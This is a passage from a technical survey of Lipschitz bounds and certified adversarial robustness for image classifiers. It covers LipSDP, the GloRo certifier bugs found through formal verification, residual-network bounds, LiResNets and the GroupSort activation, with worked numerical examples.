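The product bound is √13 · √2, or about 5.1. If we knew only that each activation has a slope between −1 and 1, the two terms could add, and the overall slope could reach 3 + 2 = 5. But ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so the second term can only subtract from the first, and the overall slope cannot exceed 3.

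Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm called LipSDP. Change the input by d, and let v₁ and v₂ be the resulting changes in the two units. The limits on ReLU's slope give two inequalities, v₁(3d − v₁) ≥ 0 and v₂(2d − v₂) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers that combine such inequalities into a proof. Here the multipliers 2 and 3 work, because

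9d² − (v₁ − v₂)² = 2 · v₁(3d − v₁) + 3 · v₂(2d − v₂) + (3d − v₁ − v₂)² + v₂².

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output change v₁ − v₂ is at most 3 times d in size.

A real network has one such inequality for every hidden unit. The requirement that the leftover terms never go negative becomes a condition on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound under that condition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose global optimum solvers can find.

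The method is hard to use on large networks because the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues offer a faster version with one multiplier per layer, which gives looser bounds, and a slower one with a multiplier for every pair of units, which is impractical for large networks. Later methods split the problem into smaller parts. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and saves more time the deeper the network is. ECLipsE (2024) works through the network one layer at a time.

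Kuang and colleagues measured how much this effort tightens the bound for a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units in each hidden layer. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer.

They then tried something much simpler. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it does change the spectral norms of the two weight matrices. An ordinary optimizer, searching for the rescaling with the smallest product of norms, reached 21.94 in 31 seconds. That is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. For networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, a common type that adjusts the step size for each weight, the remaining gap almost disappeared. This means that much of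 the improvement from semidefinite programming on such networks comes from undoing a bad choice of scale.

LipSDP also makes errors it cannot fix, because it leaves out the offsets. The true constant of f above is 1, not 3, because both units switch on at x = 0 and f(x) = ReLU(x). If we shift the second unit to get ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), the slope between 0 and 1 is 3. The two networks have the same weights, so LipSDP has to give the same answer for both. Kuang and colleagues show that the resulting error can grow in proportion to the width of a layer and multiply with depth. Units that never switch on cause a similar error. The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but any method that uses only the weights and the range of slopes has to allow a constant of a million.

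Kuang and colleagues conclude that making the product bound tight during training is better than improving on it afterwards. They added the product bound to the training objective as a penalty and replaced ReLU with pairs of sines and cosines, which never flatten out. On MNIST, this gave a lower training loss than four established designs that guarantee the bound by construction at seven of ten target bounds between 10 and 100. Test accuracy differed little, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods. Still, the result agrees with what Tsuzuku and colleagues found for networks trained with the bound.

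### Trapping the constant between two bounds

Even semidefinite programming is too slow for large networks trained without such a penalty. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, instead combined two of the methods that need the least computation. They used the product bound as an upper bound on the constant. For a lower bound, they computed the network's slope at each training example (the spectral norm of its matrix of partial derivatives) and took the largest.

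One toy example is a small network trained to separate three classes of points in the plane. The lower bound on its Lipschitz constant was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. Because the network has only two inputs, its slope could also be measured at a million points covering the whole region, and the largest value was 144.2. The lower bound was only 6% below this because the network was steepest near its decision boundary and some training examples lay close to that boundary.

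For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. With a bound that large, even a margin of 1,000 would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁴. Evaluating the lower bound on all 1.2 million training images would have taken almost as much compute as training the network, so only 200,000 were used.

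Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is the realistic one. As a check, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images where a smaller network, ResNet18, was steepest, and measured its slope at mixtures of those images. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about how the network behaves near real images, but it can't replace a certificate.

The two bounds are still useful for studying trends, because a pattern that shows up in both probably holds for the true constant. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of 16 different widths on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broader ones. The test loss peaked where the network had about as many parameters as there were training examples (50,000) and fell again for wider networks, a known pattern called double descent. Both Lipschitz bounds peaked at the same width and then fell too. Gamba, Azizpour and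 Björkman independently found the same peak in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), including in the upper bound for residual networks.

A plausible explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters has to bend sharply to pass through every training point, while a larger one can fit the same points with a smoother function. This is consistent with the law of robustness. In these experiments, the wider networks became smoother even without a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. They also fitted randomly shuffled labels more smoothly than narrower networks did.

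### A certifier that certified wrongly

The bounds discussed so far have been too high, which understates a network's robustness but keeps the certificate valid. An estimate that is too low is worse, because it inflates the certified radius. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that a widely known program could produce such low estimates.

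The program was the reference code for GloRo, a 2021 method for training networks with a large certified radius. Tobler and colleagues set out to write a certifier of the same kind in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. While doing so, they found three ways to make the GloRo code certify predictions that were not robust.

The first began with an MNIST network that was trained with no attention to robustness and classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved all the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. Kuang and colleagues use the same kind of rescaling, which does not change what the network computes. After enough rounds, the GloRo code calculated a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for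 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified.

The cause was a precaution against dividing by zero. To estimate a layer's spectral norm, the code repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and divides the result by its length to bring the length back to 1. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, in case the length is zero. This makes no difference for a vector of ordinary length. But if the weights are so small that the length drops to 10⁻¹⁰, the division leaves a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimated norm comes out too small. The repeated halving pushed one layer into this range, while the code still measured the doubled weights of the last layer correctly, so the product of the estimated norms fell far below the true value.

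The second flaw was in the comparison of scores. To compare the top score with those of the other classes, the code left out every class whose score equaled the top score, which removed tied rivals along with the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the prediction at every radius, although a tie is the least robust prediction possible. Someone with access to the weights can search for inputs that produce such ties, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

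The third came from floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and range. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything.

All three need somebody to tamper with a model or an input. That is a realistic threat, because someone could publish a tampered model with a high certified accuracy, and anyone who checked it with the reference code would get the same figure. On networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, though, the original code's certified robust accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points higher than their verified program's, so the threat doesn't mean that the results published for GloRo were badly wrong.

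### Power iteration comes from below

Fixing those bugs would leave a more general problem, which affects any certifier that relies on power iteration, the standard algorithm for estimating a spectral norm. The GloRo code was running this algorithm when the precaution against dividing by zero went wrong. Power iteration starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which W stretches the current vector.

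The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take for any vector, so the ratio for one particular vector can never exceed it. If we stop early, the estimate is too low. If the starting vector is at a right angle to the direction the matrix stretches most, the estimate may never converge to the spectral norm.

A matrix that leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 0.9 has spectral norm 1. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the first estimate of that norm is √((1 + 0.81)/2), or about 0.951, which is 5% too low. The product bound multiplies the estimates of all the layers, so the error compounds. For 20 such layers, the true product is 1, but the estimated product is 0.951²⁰, or about 0.37, which makes the certified radius about 2.7 times too large. If a program reports the customary radius of 36/255, or 0.141, only about 0.052 is justified.

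More rounds shrink the error quickly. After ten, the estimate is 0.9986 and the radius is only about 3% too large. The estimate is still too low, however, and the program cannot compute the error. In practice, the looseness of the product bound often hides the mistake, because an underestimate of a bound that is 40 times too high is probably still above the true constant. Networks trained to have a tight bound have much less of this protection.

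### Bounding from above

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a 2023 method that approaches the spectral norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm can be much larger, though, because it combines all the singular values, not just the largest.

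Gram iteration makes the biggest one dominate. Each step replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, its transpose times itself, which squares every singular value. Singular values of 1 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.81, then 1 and 0.656, then 1 and 0.43. After n steps, the method takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with n square roots. The result is an upper bound at every step, so stopping early costs some tightness but never validity. For the same matrix as before, the two methods give:

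| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

The price is that each step multiplies two whole matrices, where power iteration multiplies a matrix and a vector.

To keep the numbers manageable, the verified program rescales the matrix at every step and cuts each entry off after 16 decimal places. Cutting digits could lower the norm, so the program computes a limit on the resulting error and adds it back. It computes square roots with an ancient method that approaches the answer from above. Dafny checks that the final number is a valid bound, assuming a few textbook facts about matrices.

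The verified certifier handles only plain chains of fully connected ReLU layers without offsets. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, computing the bounds took 17 minutes on a laptop, and the certified robust accuracy at radius 0.3 was 95.40%. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden units, the bounds took 19 hours, and the certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%. The best unverified result at that radius at the time was 78.1%, with a more advanced architecture. The bounds need to be computed only once per network, and certifying a prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds.

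The certifier computes with exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. An actual network runs in floating point, so its scores differ slightly from those in the theorem. Tobler and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work. The gap matters more at lower precision. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt, a recent certified network, uses reduced precision during training to save computation, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

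## What an ordinary skip connection does to the bound

Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier accepts only plain chains of layers. The product bound covers functions applied one after another, but a residual block adds two signals, so extending the bound to residual networks requires one more rule.

### The 1 + K rule

Suppose the residual branch g has Lipschitz constant K, and send two inputs u and v through the block x + g(x). The outputs differ by (u − v) + (g(u) − g(v)). The first term is as long as the original difference, and the second is at most K times as long. The sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

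‖(u + g(u)) − (v + g(v))‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + K · ‖u − v‖ = (1 + K) · ‖u − v‖.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk et al., 2018) derives this rule and extends it to whole networks. A residual network is usually a chain of blocks, so multiplying the blocks' bounds gives a bound for the network. Many ResNets also apply a ReLU after each addition, which does not change the bound because ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1.

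An ordinary ResNet is therefore Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues say the same of every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention. But with skip connections, 1-Lipschitz layers no longer guarantee a 1-Lipschitz network. A chain of twelve 1-Lipschitz layers has a product bound of 1, while twelve residual blocks with 1-Lipschitz branches have a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. With that bound, even a margin of 10.2, like the ResNet-56's in the earlier example, certifies a radius of only 0.0018, which is less than half the smallest change an image file can record.

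The figure of 4,096 is also the number of routes through twelve blocks, 2¹², because a signal can pass through each block along either the skip connection or the branch. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of the bound for networks with any pattern of skip connections, which multiplies the constants along each route from input to output and adds up the products. Their second version splits the network wherever all routes meet and multiplies the bounds of the pieces. They describe the second as significantly tighter, but for a chain of residual blocks it is only much quicker to compute. The two bounds are equal there because expanding (1 + K)¹² gives the sum over routes.

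### Where the true constant can fall

The rule uses only K, and K does not determine the block's constant. All the branches below have K = 1, so the rule gives 2 for one block and 4,096 for twelve blocks in every row.

| Branch | One block | Constant of one block | Constant of twelve blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g(x) = x | doubles every distance | 2 | 4,096 |
| g rotates the plane by 90 degrees | rotates by 45 degrees and stretches | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 64 |
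| g(a, b) = (b, 0) | maps (a, b) to (a + b, b) | 1.62 | 12.1 |
| g(x) = −x | sends every input to zero | 0 | 0 |

The last row is possible only if the branch has a constant of at least 1. If K is below 1, the branch can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs, and *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves that the block multiplies every distance by at least 1 − K. Twelve blocks with K = 0.1 therefore multiply every distance by something between 0.28 and 3.14. Such a network never maps two different inputs to the same output, so one can recover the input from the output.

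What matters is the angle between the two terms being added. If the branch stretches a difference by the full factor K, and its output difference makes an angle θ with the original one, then the block stretches that difference by

√(1 + K² + 2K · cos θ).

This factor equals 1 + K only when θ is zero, so that the branch pushes the two inputs apart along the line that already separates them. At 90 degrees the factor is √(1 + K²), and when K = 1, any angle above 120 degrees shrinks the difference.

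In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue that the rule is therefore unlikely to be tight in a real network. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the angle between them typically differs from 90 degrees by about one degree.

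This argument is only suggestive, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, which can be stretched much more than a typical one. In the third row of the table, for example, the branch copies the second coordinate into the first, so its output is perpendicular to the direction it stretches most. The block stretches that direction by √2, but it stretches a direction between the two coordinate axes by 1.62.

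Training also aligns the directions that residual branches stretch most. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, replaced each branch of trained ResNets with its linear approximation at a given training image and compared these directions. The directions lined up both between a branch's input and its output and from one block to the next. The alignment was absent before training and did not appear in networks without skip connections.

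The rule may therefore be less loose for trained networks than the argument from random directions suggests. However, Li and Papyan also found that the branches become flatter with depth. Once the alignment sets in, the i-th branch stretches by a factor of about 1/i at most. If that held for twelve blocks from the first one on, and the directions matched perfectly, the total stretch would be

(1 + 1) · (1 + 1/2) · (1 + 1/3) · … · (1 + 1/12) = 13,

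a long way below 4,096. These are slopes at training images, however, and at the decision boundary, where robustness is settled, Li and Papyan saw exponential growth instead.

A slower calculation can take the directions into account. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends the semidefinite programming method to residual networks. The input to each block equals the network's input plus the outputs of all earlier branches, and substituting this into the constraints allows a single program to describe the whole network. On small residual networks for MNIST, the resulting bounds are tighter than the product of the 1 + K bounds. But training a network for certification requires a new bound after every training step, and solving a semidefinite program that often is far too slow.

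### GloRo: an extra class for uncertain inputs

Tobler and colleagues found the bugs in the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains a network using the network's own Lipschitz bound. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds one class to the network, which scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify the prediction.

Let j be the class with the highest score and let ε be the radius to certify. For every rival class i, let Kⱼᵢ be a bound on how fast the gap between the scores of j and i can change. The extra class receives the score

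largest value over all rivals i of [ score of i + ε · Kⱼᵢ ].

Within a distance of ε, the gap between the scores of j and i can shrink by at most ε · Kⱼᵢ. If j scores higher than the extra class, no other class can match its score anywhere within that distance, so the prediction is certified.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 3.0 and "dog", the closest rival, 2.6, and that ε is the usual 36/255. If the gap can change at a rate of at most 2, the extra class scores 2.6 + 0.28 = 2.88, which is below 3.0, so the "cat" prediction is certified. If the best available bound on that rate is 4, the extra class scores 3.16 and the prediction is not certified, even though the network computes the same function.

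Multiplying the bound for everything before the last layer by ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ gives a bound on the gap between classes i and j, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for those classes. This bound is never looser than the one Tsuzuku and colleagues used, which is √2 times a bound for all the scores together.

The extra class is never the right answer for a training example, so an ordinary classification loss penalizes the network both for wrong predictions and for correct ones that it cannot certify. Training can reduce the penalty by widening the network's margins or lowering its Lipschitz bound, which is used directly to compute the extra class's score.

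Leino and colleagues prove that if a network's local bounds certify a finite set of points, then another function exists whose global bound certifies the same points with the same predictions. A global bound has to cover a network's steepest regions, even where no images lie, but their construction uses the distance to the nearest boundary between differently labeled points. This distance has the same slope everywhere, so its global bound is no looser than its local ones. Training might still fail to find such a function, or the product bound might be too loose to certify the points.

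GloRo worked fairly well for plain convolutional networks in Leino and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, it reached a certified robust accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the better of their two baseline certified training methods. However, Li and colleagues' orthogonal convolutions had already reached about 58.3%. The steepest behavior that Leino and colleagues could find in the GloRo network showed that its true Lipschitz constant was at least 11.0, so its product bound of 15.8 was at most 44% too high. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing certified more images, 64.2%, but took over ten hours.

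### Why residual networks did badly

GloRo can train a residual network too, with 1 + K as the bound for each block. Several groups found that residual networks did not do well on certified accuracy, although one would expect them to, since ResNets beat plain networks at ordinary classification and the law of robustness suggests that smooth networks need to be large. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021), which introduced a kind of orthogonal layer, reports that switching to ResNets did not improve certified accuracy.

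Hu and colleagues suspected that the loose bound was the cause. Training penalizes a network for the steepness in its bound, whether or not the function it computes is that steep. Suppose twelve residual blocks must keep their combined bound at 2. Under the 1 + K rule, each branch can have a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.06, so it contributes almost nothing. If the branches acted at right angles to the skip connection, constants of 0.35 would keep the true stretch within the same limit, and training would have made the branches six times weaker than necessary.

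Their solution was to simplify the branch until the block's constant is easy to compute. In a linear residual network, or LiResNet, the branch is a single convolution with no activation inside it:

block(x) = x + Conv(x).

Copying the input is a convolution whose filter has a weight of 1 at the center and 0 elsewhere. Adding it to the branch's convolution gives a single convolution equivalent to the whole block, and power iteration can estimate its spectral norm directly. This is the same step as writing x + Bx as (I + B)x, and blocks of that form are the only residual blocks that Bartlett and colleagues' capacity theorem handles exactly.

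A branch that slides the filter (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) along a long one-dimensional signal has a constant of about 0.8, so the 1 + K rule gives 1.8 for the block. The skip connection adds 1 to the middle weight, so the whole block applies the filter (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which also has a constant of about 0.8. The rule gives more than twice the block's actual constant because the branch partly cancels the skip connection, as g(x) = −x does completely. In an image network, which has many channels, the skip connection adds 1 to the central weight that links each channel to itself.

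Each block feeds into MinMax, an activation that sorts values in pairs and has Lipschitz constant 1. Folding the skip connection into each block removes only the looseness inside that block. The bound for the whole network is still a product of the blocks' bounds, and it can be loose because successive blocks may stretch different directions.

Every LiResNet computes a function that some plain convolutional network with the same layers also computes, but the two behave differently in training. When the weights are close to zero, a plain convolution nearly erases the signal, while a linear residual block passes the signal forward and the gradient back almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues keep the blocks near that state by dividing each branch by the square root of the number of blocks. Earlier designs, such as RepVGG, had already folded skip connections into convolutions, but to make training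 easier rather than to tighten a bound.

Other designs keep an activation inside the block and arrange the two paths so that their sum never expands distances, for example by averaging them or making the branch a gradient step. Hu and colleagues also tried linear residual blocks in transformers, but attention was the larger obstacle there.

### A loss for many classes

Hu and colleagues also changed the loss. GloRo's extra class depends only on the most threatening competing class, so each training step pushes only that class away. When there are many classes, another soon takes its place. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the most threatening class changed between consecutive passes through the data for over 30% of the images during the first 100 passes. On CIFAR-10 the figure was about 10%.

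Their replacement, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once. The size of the increase depends on the radius that the network can currently certify against each class:

- If a wrong class already beats the correct one, EMMA adds nothing, and the network first has to learn the right answer.
- If the correct class leads but the certified radius is still below ε, EMMA raises the wrong class's score until the two are level.
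- If the certified radius has reached ε, EMMA adds the full ε · K, and the correct class keeps a lead.

The required robustness therefore grows as the network improves. Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss also raises the score of every wrong class, but by the full amount from the start of training. Hu and colleagues found that a fixed increase like this restricted the network more and gave worse results overall.

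EMMA made little difference on datasets with few classes. For a 12-block LiResNet, it raised certified robust accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.8% to about 30% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Three architectures under the same training

Hu and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks (ConvNets), conventional ResNets and LiResNets with the same loss and number of channels to separate the effect of the architecture from that of GloRo. The table gives certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 in percent, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

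| Data | Blocks | ConvNet | ResNet | LiResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 (77.9) | 60.3 (74.2) | 65.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 (72.5) | 60.0 (74.0) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1 (73.9) | 66.6 (81.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 (51.8) | 33.5 (48.4) | 37.2 (53.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 (50.6) | 33.5 (48.1) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6 (48.2) | 38.0 (54.3) |

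The ConvNets got worse with depth and then failed to train. The skip connections in the ResNets prevented that failure, but adding blocks did not help, and at six blocks the ResNet did worse than the ConvNet. Only the LiResNets improved with depth, although the gains were small and soon stopped. On CIFAR-10, their certified robust accuracy leveled off at 66.9% with 30 blocks.

The ordinary accuracies help to explain the gap. For every network that trained successfully on CIFAR-10, between 81% and 83% of the correct predictions could be certified. But the ResNets classified fewer images correctly, as one would expect if the loose bound had made them too flat during training. A better bound computed after training could not fully make up for this, because certified robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which was 74.0% on the test images for the 12-block ResNet and 80.4% for the LiResNet.

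The comparison is good evidence that training with a loose bound lowers certified accuracy, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the bound. Each ResNet block contained two convolutions with an activation between them, so the ResNets were larger than the LiResNets with the same number of blocks. Size does not explain their lower scores, since a 6-block ResNet scored 60.3% while a 12-block LiResNet, which has the same number of convolutions in its blocks, scored 66.3%. But the position of the activations could have mattered. A cleaner test would train the same ResNet twice, once with a loose bound and once with a tight one, but no tight bound can be computed quickly enough for training. The ResNets also had no batch normalization, so they differed from the ResNets people normally use.

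The comparison also doesn't show that ordinary ResNets are easier to fool. Certified robust accuracy can understate real robustness, and Hu and colleagues did not attack the networks in the table. Leino and colleagues did attack their CIFAR-10 network, which withstood a standard attack on 69.2% of the images, nearly 11 points above its certified accuracy. Its real robustness lies between the two figures. The gap could be wider for a ResNet with a looser bound. The Cayley experiments suggest the same, since residual networks built from the new layers performed competitively under attack but did not improve certified accuracy.

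Brau and colleagues describe robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network can be certifiable without being robust. For example, a linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but the classifier is fragile if that distance is small.

### The first ImageNet result

Larger LiResNets, with 12 blocks and 512 channels, reached certified robust accuracy of 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100, which were records at the time. Their training data included a million additional images from a generative model. That model was trained only on the original training images, so it added no outside data.

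Hu and colleagues also reported the first deterministic certification result on ImageNet. A network with 86 million parameters classified 45.6% of the validation images correctly, and its certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 35.0%. Certifying all 50,000 images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing had scored higher on ImageNet, but it needs about 100,000 runs of the network per image, so researchers usually tested it on 1% or 2% of the validation set.

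The same radius is a weaker guarantee on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because the network's input has 150,528 values instead of 3,072. A perturbation of size 36/255 spread evenly over an ImageNet input changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, compared with about two thirds of a step on CIFAR-10.

Increasing the number of classes also reduced accuracy. In a separate test at radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. Going from the smallest subset to the full set lowered a normally trained network's accuracy by about 10%, but lowered both the ordinary and the certified accuracy of the GloRo network by about 30%. A certified network has to keep differently labeled images at least two radii apart, which becomes harder as more classes share the same space.

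*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) kept the linear residual blocks, added eight orthogonal dense layers near the end of the network and made better use of generated images. Certified robust accuracy at the same radius rose to 78.1% on CIFAR-10, 50.1% on CIFAR-100 and 38.3% on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) later scaled Lipschitz-based certification to a billion parameters.

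## GroupSort: sorting as an activation function

LiResNets use MinMax instead of ReLU. Both activations have Lipschitz constant 1, so the product bound is the same with either, but they differ in how close the network's slope can get to that bound.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced this difference to the gradient. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes with each input value, and its length is the slope in the steepest direction. Training computes the gradient backwards from the output, and each layer transforms it. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot lengthen the gradient, but many such layers can shorten it. If ten layers each keep 90% of the length, the network has a slope of only 0.35. The certificate still uses a slope of 1, so the certified radius can be about a third of what it could have been.

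A layer that never shortens the gradient is called gradient norm preserving. This property matters for certification because the largest valid certificate at any input is the distance to the decision boundary, and Brau and colleagues point out that this distance has slope 1 almost everywhere as a function of the input.

### What ReLU cannot do

Anil and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one output computes a linear function if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has norm 1 at almost every input.

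The proof starts at the last layer. Let w₁ to wₙ be its weights, and let s₁ to sₙ be the slopes of the ReLUs feeding into it, each either 0 or 1. Once the gradient has passed back through those ReLUs, its squared length is

s₁²w₁² + s₂²w₂² + … + sₙ²wₙ².

The earlier layers cannot lengthen the gradient, so this sum must equal 1. But the squared weights add up to at most 1, so every unit with a nonzero weight must have slope 1 at almost every input. A ReLU that is always on returns its input unchanged, so the last two weight matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument removes every ReLU in the network. The proof also covers the hyperbolic tangent and any other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one number at a time and never decreases.

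The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and it isn't linear, so no such network can compute it. Huster, Chiang and Chadha had already shown this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) for largest-coordinate distance, where a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest row sum of absolute values. The obvious ReLU network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two matrices have constants 1 and 2, so its product bound is 2, and Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for |x| has a smaller bound.

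The proof adds up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU network with product bound k has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 for the network to represent |x|.

Functions with more bends need larger bounds. The W-shaped function ||x| − 1| has four straight pieces and a total of 8, so its bound must be at least 4. Subtracting another constant and taking the absolute value again can double both the number of pieces and the required bound. After ten absolute values, the function can have 1,024 pieces. It is still 1-Lipschitz, but every ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 1,024.

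Most CIFAR-10 images are far enough from other classes to allow much larger certificates than ReLU networks achieve. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of the images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of a different class. They construct a function that is robust around each of these images up to half that distance, or 2.29, which is about 16 times the usual radius. The function only measures distances to stored images and would probably do badly on new ones. But the networks they trained had certificates of similar size on training and test images, which suggests that they were too limited even to fit the training data robustly. Huster and colleagues called for "universal Lipschitz networks" that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

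Few practical tasks need a slope of exactly 1 everywhere, but ReLU's limitation also affects ordinary training. Anil and colleagues trained two MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz bound of 10, one with ReLU and one with their own activation. The steepest slope they observed was closer to 8 in the ReLU network and much nearer to 10 in the other. Tight Lipschitz limits also caused more units in ReLU networks to stay on. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were on for every training image, so those units did nothing that a linear layer couldn't do.

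### Sorting instead of clipping

GroupSort, the activation function that Anil and colleagues proposed, splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax. MaxMin turns (3, −1, 2, 5) into (3, −1, 5, 2), because the first pair is already in descending order and the second is not. FullSort treats the whole layer as one group and returns (5, 3, 2, −1). Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed the pairwise version in 2016 under another name.

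Sorting never increases the distance between two lists a and b. Let a · b be the sum of the products of their matching entries. Sorting does not change the length of a list, so

‖sort(a) − sort(b)‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 · sort(a) · sort(b).

The sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order, because if a₁ > a₂ but b₁ < b₂, exchanging b₁ and b₂ raises the sum by (a₁ − a₂)(b₂ − b₁), which is positive. Sorting both lists therefore makes the subtracted term as large as possible, so it never increases the distance between them. For example, the lists (1, 4) and (3, 2) are 2.83 apart before sorting and 1.41 apart after.

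Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz in largest-coordinate distance. Suppose no value changes by more than t. If the third-largest value was v, then at least three values were v or more. Those values are still at least v − t, so the third-largest value has dropped by at most t. Similar reasoning shows that it can rise by at most t, and the same bounds hold for every position in the sorted list.

Near any input without ties, sorting reorders the values in one fixed way, which is the same as multiplying by a permutation matrix (a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere). Backpropagation therefore reorders the gradient without changing its length. For example, MaxMin passes a gradient of (3, 4) back as (3, 4) or (4, 3), both of length 5. A pair of ReLUs with the second one off passes back (3, 0), which has length 3.

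For the whole network to preserve the gradient, the weight matrices must preserve it too. Suppose a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 computes a function with slope 1 almost everywhere. Anil and colleagues proved that one can then set all the singular values of those matrices to 1 without changing the function.

They kept the matrices close to this form with Björck orthonormalization, an algorithm from 1971. Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Spectral normalization, which needs less computation, divides a matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. This controls only the largest singular value, so the others can still shrink the gradient.

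### The absolute value by hand

With MaxMin, a network with one hidden layer of two units can compute |x| with a product bound of exactly 1:

1. The first layer multiplies x by the weights (1, −1)/√2, giving (x, −x)/√2.
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, giving (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The last layer applies the weights (1, −1)/√2, giving |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

For x = −3, the hidden values are (−3, 3)/√2 before sorting and (3, −3)/√2 after, and the output is 3. Both weight vectors have length 1, so both spectral norms are 1. Two of these networks in sequence, with an offset of −1 between them, compute the W-shaped function, and the product bound is still 1.

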